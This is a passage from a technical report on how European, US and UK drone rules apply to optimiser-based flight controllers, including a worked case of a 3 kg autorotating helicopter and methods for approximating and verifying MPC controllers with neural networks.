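In step 7 the two classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which expresses how much confidence the authority needs that the flight will stay in control:

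| Final ground risk class | Air risk a or b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I in class a, II in class b | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI |

At SAIL IV, operators should lose control less than once in 10,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 100,000 hours at SAIL V and once in 1,000,000 hours at SAIL VI.

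### What each level requires of the controller

Step 9 turns the SAIL into 17 operational safety objectives, covering areas such as crew training, maintenance, radio links and design. Each objective has a required robustness of low, medium or high. Robustness is the lower of integrity, meaning how good the measure is, and assurance, meaning how well the applicant has shown it. An excellent controller therefore has low robustness if the applicant supports it only with a signed declaration.

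The objective that bears most directly on a controller is the fifth, on system safety and reliability.

| SAIL | Who vouches for the design | Evidence on system safety |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Designer | Normally none |
| III | Designer | Hazard assessment and design appraisal |
| IV | EASA, in a design verification report | The same, plus a safety assessment to an accepted standard and a strategy for detecting and managing failures |
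| V and VI | EASA, in a type certificate | Limits on how often serious failures occur, no single failure with catastrophic effect, and software developed to an accepted standard |

None of these levels explicitly requires a readable control law or stability margins. Below SAIL V, this objective doesn't require development assurance, so the difficulty of tracing trained weights to requirements doesn't arise. From SAIL V upward, the objective requires development assurance only for software whose errors could contribute to hazardous or catastrophic failures.

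SAIL II has an exception for designs with novel or complex features with which the designer has very little operating experience. An implicit control law would probably qualify. The designer must then state that the design minimises the hazards of probable failures, and a short written justification with functional diagrams is enough to support that statement. At SAIL III, EASA accepts a similar document for the design appraisal. A diagram that shows the solver only as a labelled box could therefore be enough, even though it doesn't show whether the solver converges.

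EASA's definition of a failure leaves another gap. A failure is the loss of a function or a malfunction, while errors "may cause failures but are not considered failures". A broken sensor clearly belongs in a hazard assessment. A solver that runs correctly but stops short of the optimum in one corner of the flight envelope has no broken part, so an analyst checking components one by one may miss it. A careful assessor would add "no usable command from the optimiser" to the list of malfunctions.

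Operators can also rely on flight experience up to SAIL III. Tests without a loss of control must total at least 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III, and they must include the operating limits and the corners of the envelope. EASA considers the method infeasible for SAIL IV and above. The method suits a controller without a written law because it does not depend on how the controller works internally. The section on testing discusses how much these hours prove.

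### Containment can bring software back in

In step 8, the operator considers the people just outside the planned area, whom a runaway drone might reach. The required containment can be low, medium or high. For low and medium containment, either no probable single failure may take the drone out of its operational volume, or the designer must show that this happens less than once in 1,000 flight hours. High containment requires a rate of less than once in 10,000 hours, or an equivalent argument about rarer failures.

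Medium and high containment also have a software requirement that does not depend on the SAIL. If a software error could directly send the drone beyond the safety buffer on the ground, the developer must have followed a recognised standard. For a drone flown by MPC, this could cover the solver, the model and any trained weights. The designer can avoid much of the difficulty by adding an independent device that ends the flight at the boundary, because a controller error would then not lead directly to an escape.

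For operations up to SAIL II, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) lets applicants support a flight termination system with a design checklist and a set of tests. These cover the termination system, so the optimiser does not have to be examined.

### The airworthiness route

From SAIL IV upwards, the fourth safety objective requires components essential to safe operation to meet an airworthiness design standard. EASA recommends its Special Condition for Light UAS, a set of drone design requirements that also covers structure and flight performance. An analysis of the control law would most naturally help show adequate flight performance, although a designer may be able to use other evidence.

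The Special Condition has a medium-risk version for SAIL III and IV and a high-risk version for SAIL V and VI. In its replies to comments on a draft, EASA explained that two of the medium-risk requirements, on containment and on mitigations built into the design, do not depend on the SAIL. EASA publishes means of compliance for individual requirements. According to sUAS News' *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* (2024), the designer declares compliance at SAIL III on standard forms. EASA issued the final *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025) for the high-risk version in February 2025.

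### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US rules depend less on a calculated risk score. According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*, the FAA finalised Part 107 in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and amended it in 2021 to allow some flights over people. Most of these drones need no airworthiness certificate, and the rule does not require anyone to explain how their controllers work. The drones must stay in sight unless the operator gets an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes this restriction as a serious handicap in disasters, when the areas to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

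For flights over people, Part 107 limits the injury an impact could cause. Two of its four categories set the limit at the injury from a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 foot-pounds of energy (15 or 34 J). They also exclude drones with exposed rotating parts that could cut skin, so a model helicopter with bare rotor blades would fail even if it landed gently.

For larger or riskier projects, section 21.17(b) of the federal regulations lets the FAA write certification criteria for a special class of aircraft that has no standards of its own. The FAA certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone this way in 2022, based mainly on flight tests of its durability and reliability. The software criteria required testing, control of changes and a system for recording defects. A designer could meet such criteria without tracing each line of code or neural network weight to a requirement.

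The FAA has proposed a third route, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says the proposal is performance-based and excludes carrying people. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* says flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries. Instead of applying for a type certificate, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards, so those standards would determine how closely anyone examines a controller.

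Part 108 is not yet law. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since July and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. Its contents were not yet public when the review began, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026).

The United Kingdom kept the three European categories after leaving the EU, and in 2025 its Civil Aviation Authority adopted a national version of SORA, also based on edition 2.5. The main difference is that approved private assessors can examine the design of a drone, and the authority can then certify the drone for a given SAIL. Riskier operations still require more evidence about the controller.

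### A 3 kg helicopter over a suburb

Suppose an operator wants to fly a 3 kg helicopter, like the one Dalamagkidis and colleagues simulated, over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Its 1.25 m rotor puts it in the column for drones up to 3 m, so its intrinsic ground risk class is 6. It is too light to break through an ordinary roof, and most people are indoors most of the time, so sheltering lowers the class to 5.

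Low-level airspace over a town normally starts in air risk class c. At that class, the SAIL is IV for any ground risk class up to 5, and credit for autorotation would gain the operator nothing. So the operator keeps the helicopter in sight, which for a rotor of this size means within about 430 m, and the air risk falls to b. The SAIL then depends on the credit:

| People per km², below | No credit for autorotation | Medium robustness | High robustness |
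|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | III | II | II |
| 5,000 | IV | III | II |
| 50,000 | V | IV | III |

In the suburb, credit at medium robustness lowers the SAIL from IV to III. The designer can then declare that the helicopter's design meets the requirements, instead of needing EASA to verify that it does.

EASA lists autorotation as an example of an M2 mitigation, so the operator does not have to argue that it is eligible. To show medium robustness under EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023), the designer must demonstrate that the mitigation reduces the risk to people by about 90%, works reliably when control is lost, and adds no new danger.

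One accepted way to show the 90% reduction in risk is to keep the impact energy below 175 J. For a 3 kg helicopter, this means a speed below 10.8 m/s. In the simulations, the helicopter descended steadily at 6.9 m/s, or 71 J, before the controller began to brake, so it would meet this criterion in still air even without the final flare. The designers aimed for 15 J, which is far stricter than the credit requires.

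The designer therefore needs convincing evidence that no permitted starting state leads to a stalled rotor or an impact above 10.8 m/s, which is much less demanding than proving that every command is optimal. A late flare or a slightly suboptimal command matters little, but a stalled rotor would invalidate the argument, because a helicopter without thrust exceeds 175 J after falling about 6 m. The stall limit is also one that the solver can break if it stops before converging.

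Meeting the energy criterion is not enough, because the 90% reduction must also account for immediate hazards after the impact, such as fire and flying debris. Both are relevant to this helicopter, which carries petrol and has a spinning rotor.

**Reliability.** The designer must carry out at least 30 representative activations, all successful. At least one activation must take place in a representative flight state, and the others may be done on the ground if they exercise the whole chain of elements. A system that worked only 90% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row, so the tests are reasonable evidence of 90% reliability under the conditions tested.

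The rule fits a parachute better than an autorotation controller. A parachute's release mechanism does much the same thing on a test stand as in the air. The controller works only in a closed loop with a falling helicopter, so a ground test has to simulate the air and the rotor, and its result is only as reliable as the simulation. A parachute also deploys only once, whereas the controller issues well over a hundred commands in a descent from 120 m, in states that vary with height, speed and the delay after the engine fails.

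The missing control law matters most at this point in the case. Engineers could work out the hardest starting states from a written law and test those, but with the optimiser they have to search for them in simulation. EASA also requires the designer to state the operating limits, such as a maximum wind, beyond which the mitigation no longer achieves its effect. Those limits would have to come from the same search.

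To show independence, the designer must list the probable malfunctions that could cause a crash and explain how the mitigation would work after each one. No single failure may both bring the helicopter down and disable the mitigation. The mitigation still works after an engine failure, and after a fault in the normal flight computer if the emergency controller has its own processor and power supply. It does not work after the collective actuator jams, because autorotation needs the same actuator and blades. At medium robustness the designer needs to consider only probable failures, meaning those expected at least once in the drone's operating life, but it may be hard to show that an actuator jam on a small model helicopter is not one of them. A parachute would largely avoid the problem. The problem would be just as serious for a controller with an explicit control law.

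The operator must also check that the safety buffer on the ground is still wide enough. A descent from 120 m at 6.9 m/s takes about 17 seconds. In that time, a helicopter drifting with an 8 m/s wind would travel nearly 140 m, more than the 120 m buffer that SORA's simplest rule provides. The safety argument must therefore also cover the separate controller that holds the helicopter's position.

The credit can also raise the containment requirement. If the flight passes within a kilometre of an outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 people, a drone of this size needs only low containment at SAIL IV but medium at SAIL III. An operator who claims the credit would then have to meet the software requirement for medium containment or fit an independent termination system.

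Some operators can get the same one-point reduction in class without anyone examining the emergency controller. If the crew can watch most of the ground below and steer away from people, the operator needs only documented procedures and a declaration.

### Asking for the larger credit

At high robustness, the credit is two points, which lowers the suburban flight to SAIL II. The rules then require almost no evidence about the normal flight controller, but EASA must verify the autorotation system. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2024) proposes a method that requires a 99% reduction in risk and automatic activation, and it warns that mitigations are no alternative to "a safe and reliable UAS design".

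The draft would accept an impact energy of at most 80 J, provided the designer also minimises the risk of cuts. It includes the wind in the calculation:

E = ½m(v_z² + v_wind²).

With a vertical speed v_z of 6.9 m/s, the 3 kg helicopter stays within 80 J only in winds up to 2.4 m/s. With the simulated touchdown speed of 0.8 m/s, the wind limit rises to 7.3 m/s. The flare hardly mattered for the smaller credit, but for the larger one the helicopter needs it to stay within 80 J on an ordinary breezy day.

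The formula defines v_z as the terminal velocity after activation, which suits a parachute that descends at a constant speed. For a helicopter that brakes in the last few metres, EASA would have to decide which speed to use. If it accepted the touchdown speed, the evidence would have to cover the final braking and the moments when the blades reach their stall limit. The designers could not confirm that the solver had settled during those parts of the descent.

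The operator has more to gain over a dense city, with up to 50,000 people per square kilometre. Without any credit, the flight is at SAIL V and the helicopter needs a type certificate. Medium robustness lowers the flight to SAIL IV, where EASA verifies the design without a type certificate and the fifth objective no longer requires a software development standard. With thirty successful activations and a sound failure analysis, the operator could therefore avoid putting the normal flight controller through the assurance process that suits it least.

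## Can a checkable copy of the control law be made?

When an authority wants evidence about the controller itself, a designer can remove the optimiser from the aircraft. Engineers solve the optimisation problem on the ground for the states the aircraft may meet, then load a fixed function that gives the same or nearly the same commands. The function can be exact for small linear problems. For most others it is a trained neural network, and how well it can replace the optimiser depends on how far their commands can differ.

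### One linear rule per region

Engineers call an exact copy explicit MPC. It requires a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits. The scalar example, which minimises (x + u)² + u² with u between −1 and 1, shows why the hidden law then consists of linear pieces.

Each of the law's three pieces comes from an assumption about which limits are active. If neither limit is active, u = −x/2, which stays within the limits only while x is between −2 and 2. If the lower limit is active, u = −1, which is best only for x above 2. If the upper limit is active, u = 1, which is best only for x below −2.

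Larger problems work the same way. Engineers guess which limits the best plan will touch (the active limits), treat those as equations and ignore the rest. The conditions for an optimum then become linear equations, whose solution has the form u = Kx + c. The guess is correct wherever the plan respects the ignored limits and relaxing any active limit would not make the plan worse. These conditions are linear inequalities in x, so they define a flat-sided region of the state space. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses the fact that each set of active limits determines one region and one gain matrix, provided the active limits are independent.

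In flight, the computer finds the region that contains the current state and applies that region's formula. With a search tree, the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of regions, so the running time is short and easy to bound.

The result is an explicit control law. An engineer can compute stability margins inside each region, and the MPC stability proof still covers switching between regions because the commands are the same as the original MPC's. Each row of the table also corresponds to a known set of active limits, so an inspector can trace it to requirements in a way that is impossible for a trained weight.

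### How the table grows

*Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) explains that finding every region means going through every possible set of active limits. With p limits there are 2ᵖ sets, but many never occur. For example, if only a single command is limited, at most 3ᴺ sets can occur in a plan of N steps.

Actual tables can be much smaller than this. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, computed the regions for an inverted pendulum on a cart, which has four states and one command. They found 91 regions for a horizon of three steps, 191 for four, 323 for five and 1,638 for ten. Over this range, the number of regions grows roughly as the horizon length to the power 2.4, which is much slower than exponential growth.

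The calculation is harder for larger systems. For two masses connected by springs, with four states and a horizon of five steps, Fabiani and Goulart obtained 2,235 regions in two minutes. With a second command, they obtained 9,161 regions in more than 13 minutes. In their four other examples, with up to eight states, the calculation had not finished after an hour. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) still calls exponential growth with the horizon the method's main challenge.

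Explicit MPC also cannot reproduce the autorotation controller of Dalamagkidis and colleagues, because that controller uses a nonlinear helicopter model. A designer could linearise the model, but the table would be exact only for the linearised problem.

A neural network can in principle represent any explicit MPC table exactly. Karg and Lucia prove this for networks of ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Any continuous piecewise-linear function is the difference of two bowl-shaped ones. Each of those is the maximum of several linear functions, and a deep enough network can compute that maximum. In their example, a law with only five regions, they found the weights by training and stopped once the largest error fell below 0.001, which they counted as exact. A designer who relies on training must therefore decide how much error the aircraft can tolerate.

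### Designing for an imperfect copy

Let κ(x) be the MPC command in state x. Suppose the network's command is κ(x) + e, where the error e is never larger than ε. Suppose also that changing the command by some amount never changes the next state by more than L times that amount. Then

|f(x, κ(x) + e) − f(x, κ(x))| ≤ L|e| ≤ Lε.

So the aircraft moves as it would if the original MPC were flying it and a disturbance of at most Lε acted on it at every step. Robust MPC can account for such disturbances. The designer first chooses ε, then designs an MPC controller that tolerates disturbances up to Lε and trains the network to copy that controller. If the network's error stays within ε, the robust stability proof also applies to the network.

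The tolerance reduces the range of states the controller can handle. For example, suppose the unstable plant is x⁺ = 2x + u, with commands between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1. The MPC controller may plan only commands between −0.9 and 0.9, so that the copy stays within the actuator's range. When the MPC command is −0.9, the copy could send −0.8 instead. The largest x from which control is guaranteed therefore falls from 1 to 0.8, a drop of 2ε.

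Over a longer plan, the planner can lose much more of its permitted range, because the effects of earlier errors grow. Alsmeier and colleagues give the example of a 1 kg drone that controls its height. A command error of up to 3 newtons can change the drone's speed by up to 0.15 m/s in one 0.05-second step. After 29 steps, the planner has to shrink the permitted range of heights by 31% and the range of speeds by 37% to leave room for these errors. An error of 3 newtons is 30% of the thrust the drone needs to hover, though they describe it as small relative to the thrust range of −30 to 30 newtons.

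The guarantee also covers only practical stability, so the state may end up near the target rather than on it. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, restore exact convergence by switching to an explicit linear law close to the target. Their proof requires a very small error outside that region. For an unstable plant with two states and commands between −2 and 2, they set ε at 0.00026, generated six million training examples and used a network with more than a million weights.

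A network that copies an ordinary MPC controller, with no reserve for errors, can violate limits even when it looks accurate, because optimal plans often lie exactly on a limit and a tiny error in the wrong direction crosses it. In the water-tank example of *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, only 39% of the network's plans respected all the limits, although it was tested on the same 6,372 states used to train it. A correction that repeatedly solved a small convex problem raised this to 99.92%. The corrected controller took 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 140 for the original solver and 0.04 for the network alone. But the correction puts an iterative solver back on the aircraft, so the designer must again limit its iterations and specify what happens if it fails.

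### Checking the error on random states

The simplest way to check ε is to draw states at random, run both controllers and count how often they agree to within ε. Alsmeier and colleagues trace this approach to a 2018 method by Hertneck and colleagues, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent tests give a certain pass rate, the true pass rate is lower by more than t with a probability of at most

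exp(−2nt²).

For a tolerance t of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this probability must be 0.01, so

n = ln(100)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,000.

Karg and Lucia use a version that also limits how far the true rate can exceed the measured one, and it needs about 26,500 tests. The method's main advantage is that neither number of tests depends on how many states the aircraft has. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 raises the first number from about 23,000 to 2.3 million.

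Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests than necessary when almost every test passes. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing 459 tests in a row would be below 1%. Yu and colleagues therefore use an inequality that accounts for the measured variation in the results. If no test fails, their formula requires about 1,240 tests for a tolerance of 0.01 and about 12,400 for 0.001.

No matter how many tests pass, they can only show that the bound holds for some proportion of states, but the robust stability proof needs it to hold at every state the aircraft visits. An autorotation from 120 m takes about 17 seconds, or 170 commands at 10 Hz. If each command independently had a 99% chance of being within the bound, there would be only an 18% chance that all 170 were. In reality, errors cluster in particular regions, so some descents might contain none and others many.

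Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whole trajectories. A starting state passes only if the copy stays within the bound until the plant reaches the region around the target. This gives a probability that a flight from a random starting state will pass the test, which is much closer to what a safety assessment needs. That probability still depends on how the testers choose the starting states. If they sample uniformly but engine failures mostly happen during climb, the measured pass rate may not apply in service.

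Karg and Lucia also test whole trajectories, but they check directly whether the plant breaks a limit. They do not need the MPC controller as a reference, so they can use a more detailed simulator than the model inside the controller. Such a test can reveal errors in the controller's model that comparing the copy with the original would miss, because both would share them.

### Computing the largest error exactly

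For a ReLU network that copies linear MPC, engineers can find the true worst case. Take a slightly inaccurate copy of the three-piece law:

u = 1 − max(0, 1 + 0.45x) + max(0, 0.45x − 1).

The correct weights are 0.5. Testing the copy at x = −3, 0 and 3 shows no error. But the law and the copy both consist of straight pieces, so their difference does too. The largest error must therefore occur at a corner of one of them or at an end of the range. The law has corners at x = ±2 and the copy at about ±2.22. At x = 2 the law gives −1 and the copy gives −0.9, and checking the other corners confirms that 0.1 is the largest error.

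A realistic controller has far too many corners to list. Fabiani and Goulart turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem where some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each node of the network has one such variable to record whether it is on, and each MPC limit has one to record whether it is active. Linear inequalities connect these variables to the state and to the two commands. A solver then maximises the difference between the commands, and it can rule out large groups of 0/1 combinations at once. Its answer includes the state where the worst error occurs, which engineers can add to the training data.

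The method was tested on six arrangements of masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight states and up to three commands. The networks had between 41 and 73 nodes. With commands limited to between −1 and 1, each network's largest error was between 0.002 and 0.283, and computing it took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. All six networks met the condition for settling near the target. Four also met a second condition, on how quickly the error changes near the target, which guarantees that the system settles exactly on it. The two that failed it still performed almost as well as the original MPC in simulation.

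These plants could tolerate large controller errors because masses held by springs and dampers come to rest by themselves. In two of the six cases the permitted error was above 1.5, so even a controller that always sent zero would have met the first condition. The permitted error would be much smaller for an unstable aircraft. Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities used to calculate the permitted error numerically, so only part of the certificate is exact.

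The method's main limitations are that it needs a linear model and that its computing time rises steeply with the number of commands. Where it applies, it gives a certifier the strongest guarantee of the three methods, because no state in the permitted range can have an error larger than the maximum it computes.

### Covering the state space with data

The third method also works for nonlinear MPC. It relies on the fact that if two functions nearly agree at one point and neither changes quickly, they must nearly agree close by as well. Let x* be a training state at distance d from x. The difference between the MPC command and the network's command at x is at most the sum of three parts:

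- the change in the MPC command between x and x*, at most L_MPC·d;
- the network's error at x* itself, at most ε_D;
- the change in the network's command between x* and x, at most L_NN·d.

L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC law and the network. The total stays within ε if

d ≤ (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

The engineers then need enough training states to put one within this distance of every permitted state. In the scalar example, the law has a slope of 0.5 and the copy has a slope of 0.45. With training states at −3, 0 and 3, every state between −3 and 3 is within 1.5 of a training state, so the formula bounds the error at about 1.4. The true maximum is 0.1. Closer spacing would lower the bound, but the formula always uses the worst case, in which the two functions diverge as fast as their Lipschitz constants allow.

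The theorem that Alsmeier and colleagues published in October 2026 combines this bound with robust MPC. It concludes that, with probability one, the network keeps the plant within its limits and settles it near the target. Its main assumptions are:

- The model, limits and costs are smooth, and the robust MPC has a suitable terminal set and terminal law.
- Nearly everywhere, the active limits are independent of one another, each really affects the plan, and the plan is a strict local optimum. Exceptions may occur only on sets of zero volume, such as the boundaries between regions.
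- Small random disturbances act on the plant, so the chance of landing exactly on one of these exceptions is zero.
- Every other permitted state has a training state within distance d, in the same neighbourhood where the MPC law varies smoothly.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. A dense grid ensures that a training state is near enough, but not that it lies in the same smooth neighbourhood. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the grid spacing partly to heuristic tuning. If the law is continuous across the boundary, this matters little because the Lipschitz bounds still apply. The problem is serious when the command jumps, as when an optimiser steers left around an obstacle from one state and right from the next. A continuous network cannot copy a jump larger than 2ε to within ε, however many training states it has, because its output must pass through the values in between.

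### The reactor test

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor whose state is the concentrations of four substances. Every half minute, the controller sets the feed concentration of one substance to between 1.0 and 1.5 mol/L. They chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of that range, and allowed an error of 0.01 on the training data.

They estimated L_MPC by making small changes to the state at 10,000 points, which gave 3.15, and held L_NN to 3.5 by rescaling the weights during training. The formula then gives

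d = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006.

The training set needed 6,417,883 states to cover the permitted states at this distance, and the MPC problem had to be solved for each one. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 32 nodes and about 2,300 weights and offsets. Its largest error on the training data was 0.0014.

In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, all from new starting states, neither controller broke a limit. The network's largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the guaranteed bound. The network took an average of 0.59 milliseconds to compute each command, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the robust MPC.

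The test supports the theorem but does not show that all of its conditions hold. The least well-supported number is probably L_MPC, because the law might change faster somewhere between the 10,000 sampled points. Because the network fits its training data better than required, with an error of 0.0014, the bound would still hold if L_MPC were as high as about 4.6, or 45% above the estimate. A certifier would want either a proven upper limit or an argument that the law cannot be that much steeper than estimated.

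The guarantee also makes the planner work within tighter limits. Because the reactor model can amplify an error by a factor of 1.11 at each step, the planner has to shrink the permitted range of each concentration by about a quarter by the last step of its ten-step plan. Of the disturbance it allows for at every step, 0.0025 covers the network's error and only 0.001 covers everything else.

### The price of more dimensions

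The number of training states grows exponentially with the number of state variables in the plant. The table assumes a grid of 50 points per axis and the reactor's average of 20.73 milliseconds per MPC solution on one processor.

| States of the plant | Grid points | Time to compute the commands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 52 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 43 minutes |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 36 hours |
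| 6 | 15.6 billion | 10 years |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 160 billion years |

A rigid aircraft has twelve states: three each for position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation. Covering them with a grid of points would take 160,000 years, even on a million processors. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 16 with four states and by 4,096 with twelve.

Designers can reduce the number of training states by leaving out state variables that do not affect the command, or by dividing the control task, as the autorotation designers did when they gave attitude and sideways motion to a separate controller. They can also space the data unevenly. The method that Castillo and colleagues used for insulin dosing places training states closer together where the MPC command changes quickly and farther apart elsewhere. This takes fewer training states than using the closest spacing everywhere,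 but the number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Choosing ε also requires a compromise, because a larger ε allows more widely spaced data but forces the robust planner to keep a larger margin. Reducing ε shrinks that margin but requires much more data and a more accurate network. For a plant with many states, there may be no value that keeps both the margin and these requirements manageable.

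Sampling avoids this problem because it needs the same 23,000 tests for four state variables or twelve. It needs fewer tests because its guarantee is weaker. It allows the error to exceed the bound in an unknown set of states, whereas coverage aims to bound the error at every permitted state.

### What the copy gives a certifier

The clearest gain is a predictable running time. In the drone example of Alsmeier and colleagues, the controller must send a command every 50 milliseconds. On a laptop, the MPC solver took 42 milliseconds on average but 214 in the worst case, so it would sometimes have missed its deadline. The network took at most 2 milliseconds.

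The copy also has no memory. Engineers generate the training data offline, so they can let the solver run until it converges, and the network learns one command for each state. This removes the interaction between the plant and a solver that has not converged from the closed loop. But if the problem has several local optima, the engineers must make the solver choose among them consistently, or neighbouring training states may have contradictory commands.

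A fixed function of the state is also suited to formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that no permitted input produces an unsafe output. The error bound gives engineers a software requirement they can test, that the command stay within ε of a reference. They would have to check this on the final code, since rounding the weights for a small processor adds more error.

The certifier cannot read the control law from the copy, since the reactor network's 2,300 numbers are no easier to interpret than those of any other network. Explicit MPC is easier to read but needs more memory. For the system with 2,235 regions, the linear formulas alone could take up to 11,175 numbers, while Fabiani and Goulart's network for the same system has about 540.

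Even an accurate copy does not show that the original was right. If the MPC controller has a poor model or a badly chosen limit, the copy reproduces the fault. In the autorotation design, the network would have reproduced the faulty first overspeed limit. A copy can also fail to enforce a limit that the original enforced, as happened with the propeller tilt rate on the tilting-propeller drone. Robust MPC can allow for model error, but only if someone establishes how large the error might be, and this allowance uses part of the same reserve that covers the copying error.

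The autorotation controller would be a fairly good candidate for copying. It has only three states, so a grid of 50 points per axis needs 125,000 solutions. If each solution takes 95 milliseconds, the time the designers' slowed processor needed for 500 iterations, one computer could generate them all in about three hours. The grid would need much closer spacing where a limit becomes active, because the command changes sharply there. But the original controller has no margin for copying errors and no stability proof for the flare, so even a tight bound on the copy's error would not be enough to guarantee a safe landing.

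## Can the behaviour be proved without a readable law?

Engineers can prove properties of a neural network's behaviour without interpreting its weights. A proof needs a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs, and a calculation that covers every input in the set at once. For the clipped scalar law, a useful property is that the command never pushes the plant further from zero, so whenever x is between 0 and 4, u must be zero or negative.

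### Bounds through two neurons

The network with two nodes that reproduces this law is

u = 1 − max(0, 1 + x/2) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds at each step from the bounds at the step before. For x between 0 and 4, the first node's output is between 1 and 3. The second node's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The command is therefore at least 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and at most 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

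These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, since the true range of u is −1 to 0. The upper bound combines the first node's output at x = 0 with the second node's output at x = 4, although x cannot have both values at once. If the range of x is split in two, the same calculation gives −1 to 0 for x between 0 and 2, and −2 to 0 for x between 2 and 4. Together, these prove that u is never positive.

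Keeping x in the formula gives better bounds without splitting. The first node is on throughout the range, so u = −x/2 + r, where r is the second node's output. On this range r never rises above the line x/4, which joins its values at the two ends, and never falls below x/2 − 1. So u is at least −1 and at most −x/4, which puts it between −1 and 0, its true range. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) describes CROWN, a method that carries lines like these through every layer, and a refinement that adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds.

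### Exact solvers and the value of tight bounds

An exact solver gives each node a variable s that is 1 when the node is on and 0 when it is off, as in the error calculations of the previous section. For the second node, with x between 0 and 4, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x/2 − 1, r ≤ s, r ≤ x/2 − 1 + (1 − s).

When s = 1, the constraints force r to equal x/2 − 1, and when s = 0, they force r to be zero. The solver starts by letting s take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easy. If the answer proves the property, the solver stops. Otherwise it tries s = 0 and s = 1 separately, then does the same for other nodes.

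How much the solver has to search depends on the bounds in the constraints. Here they come from the node's input range of −1 to 1, and the relaxed problem limits r to x/4, which proves the property immediately. If an engineer had entered careless bounds of −10 and 10, the relaxed problem would allow r to reach x/4 + 4.5, and the solver would have to examine the cases. Computing better bounds before the search is called bound tightening.

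Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks, each with six layers of ten nodes, to copy an MPC controller for a linear plant with four states and two commands. They then tried to find how far the state could move in a given direction over four time steps, allowing an hour for each problem.

| Method for the bounds | Average time to compute them | Average time to solve | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
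| Intervals | 0.03 seconds | 996 seconds | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.35 seconds | 933 seconds | 73 |
| Linear programs, tightest version | 85 seconds | 272 seconds | 96 |
| Exact solver for every node | 1,126 seconds | 6 seconds | 100 |

The solving times cover only the problems that every method solved. Exact bounds take almost 19 minutes, but engineers can reuse them for every direction they check. The networks are tiny and the plant would settle without any control, so these times are not encouraging for an unstable aircraft with twelve states.

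### From one command to a whole flight

Research on proofs for flight networks began largely with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had compressed its large table of advice into 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 nodes and an output for each of the five possible pieces of advice. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of these networks, such as that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

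ACAS Xu remains the best-known test problem, but it is easier in some ways than a flight controller. Kessler and colleagues point out that its networks choose from a short list, while a controller's output is continuous. The ACAS Xu properties also limit each input separately, whereas a property such as "above the target line" relates two inputs, and not every verifier accepts such properties.

Proofs about single commands also leave out the aircraft's response. Reachability analysis includes it by computing, for each time step, a set that contains every state the aircraft and controller together could reach from a given set of starting states. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, no flight that begins in one of those starting states can enter that region during the period analysed.

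Small overestimates accumulate from step to step. Take the plant x⁺ = x + u with the two-node network, starting anywhere between 0 and 2. The true range halves at each step: 0 to 1, then 0 to 0.5, then 0 to 0.25. Interval bounds give −1 to 2, then −2 to 2.5, then −3.25 to 3.75, because the ranges of x and u are added as if the two were unrelated. A stable loop could therefore look as if it might diverge. In a similar comparison over three steps, Sosnin and Tsay found that only the exact solver's bounds shrank as the plant settled. The bounds from every other method grew exponentially, although much more slowly for the better methods.

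Tools for closed loops therefore use more flexible shapes than intervals. CORA, for example, uses zonotopes, flat-sided sets that can represent relations between variables. Kessler and colleagues report that the standard test problems still have small networks and fairly simple equations of motion. None of the tools in the 2024 round of the field's annual competition could verify the spacecraft-docking problem.

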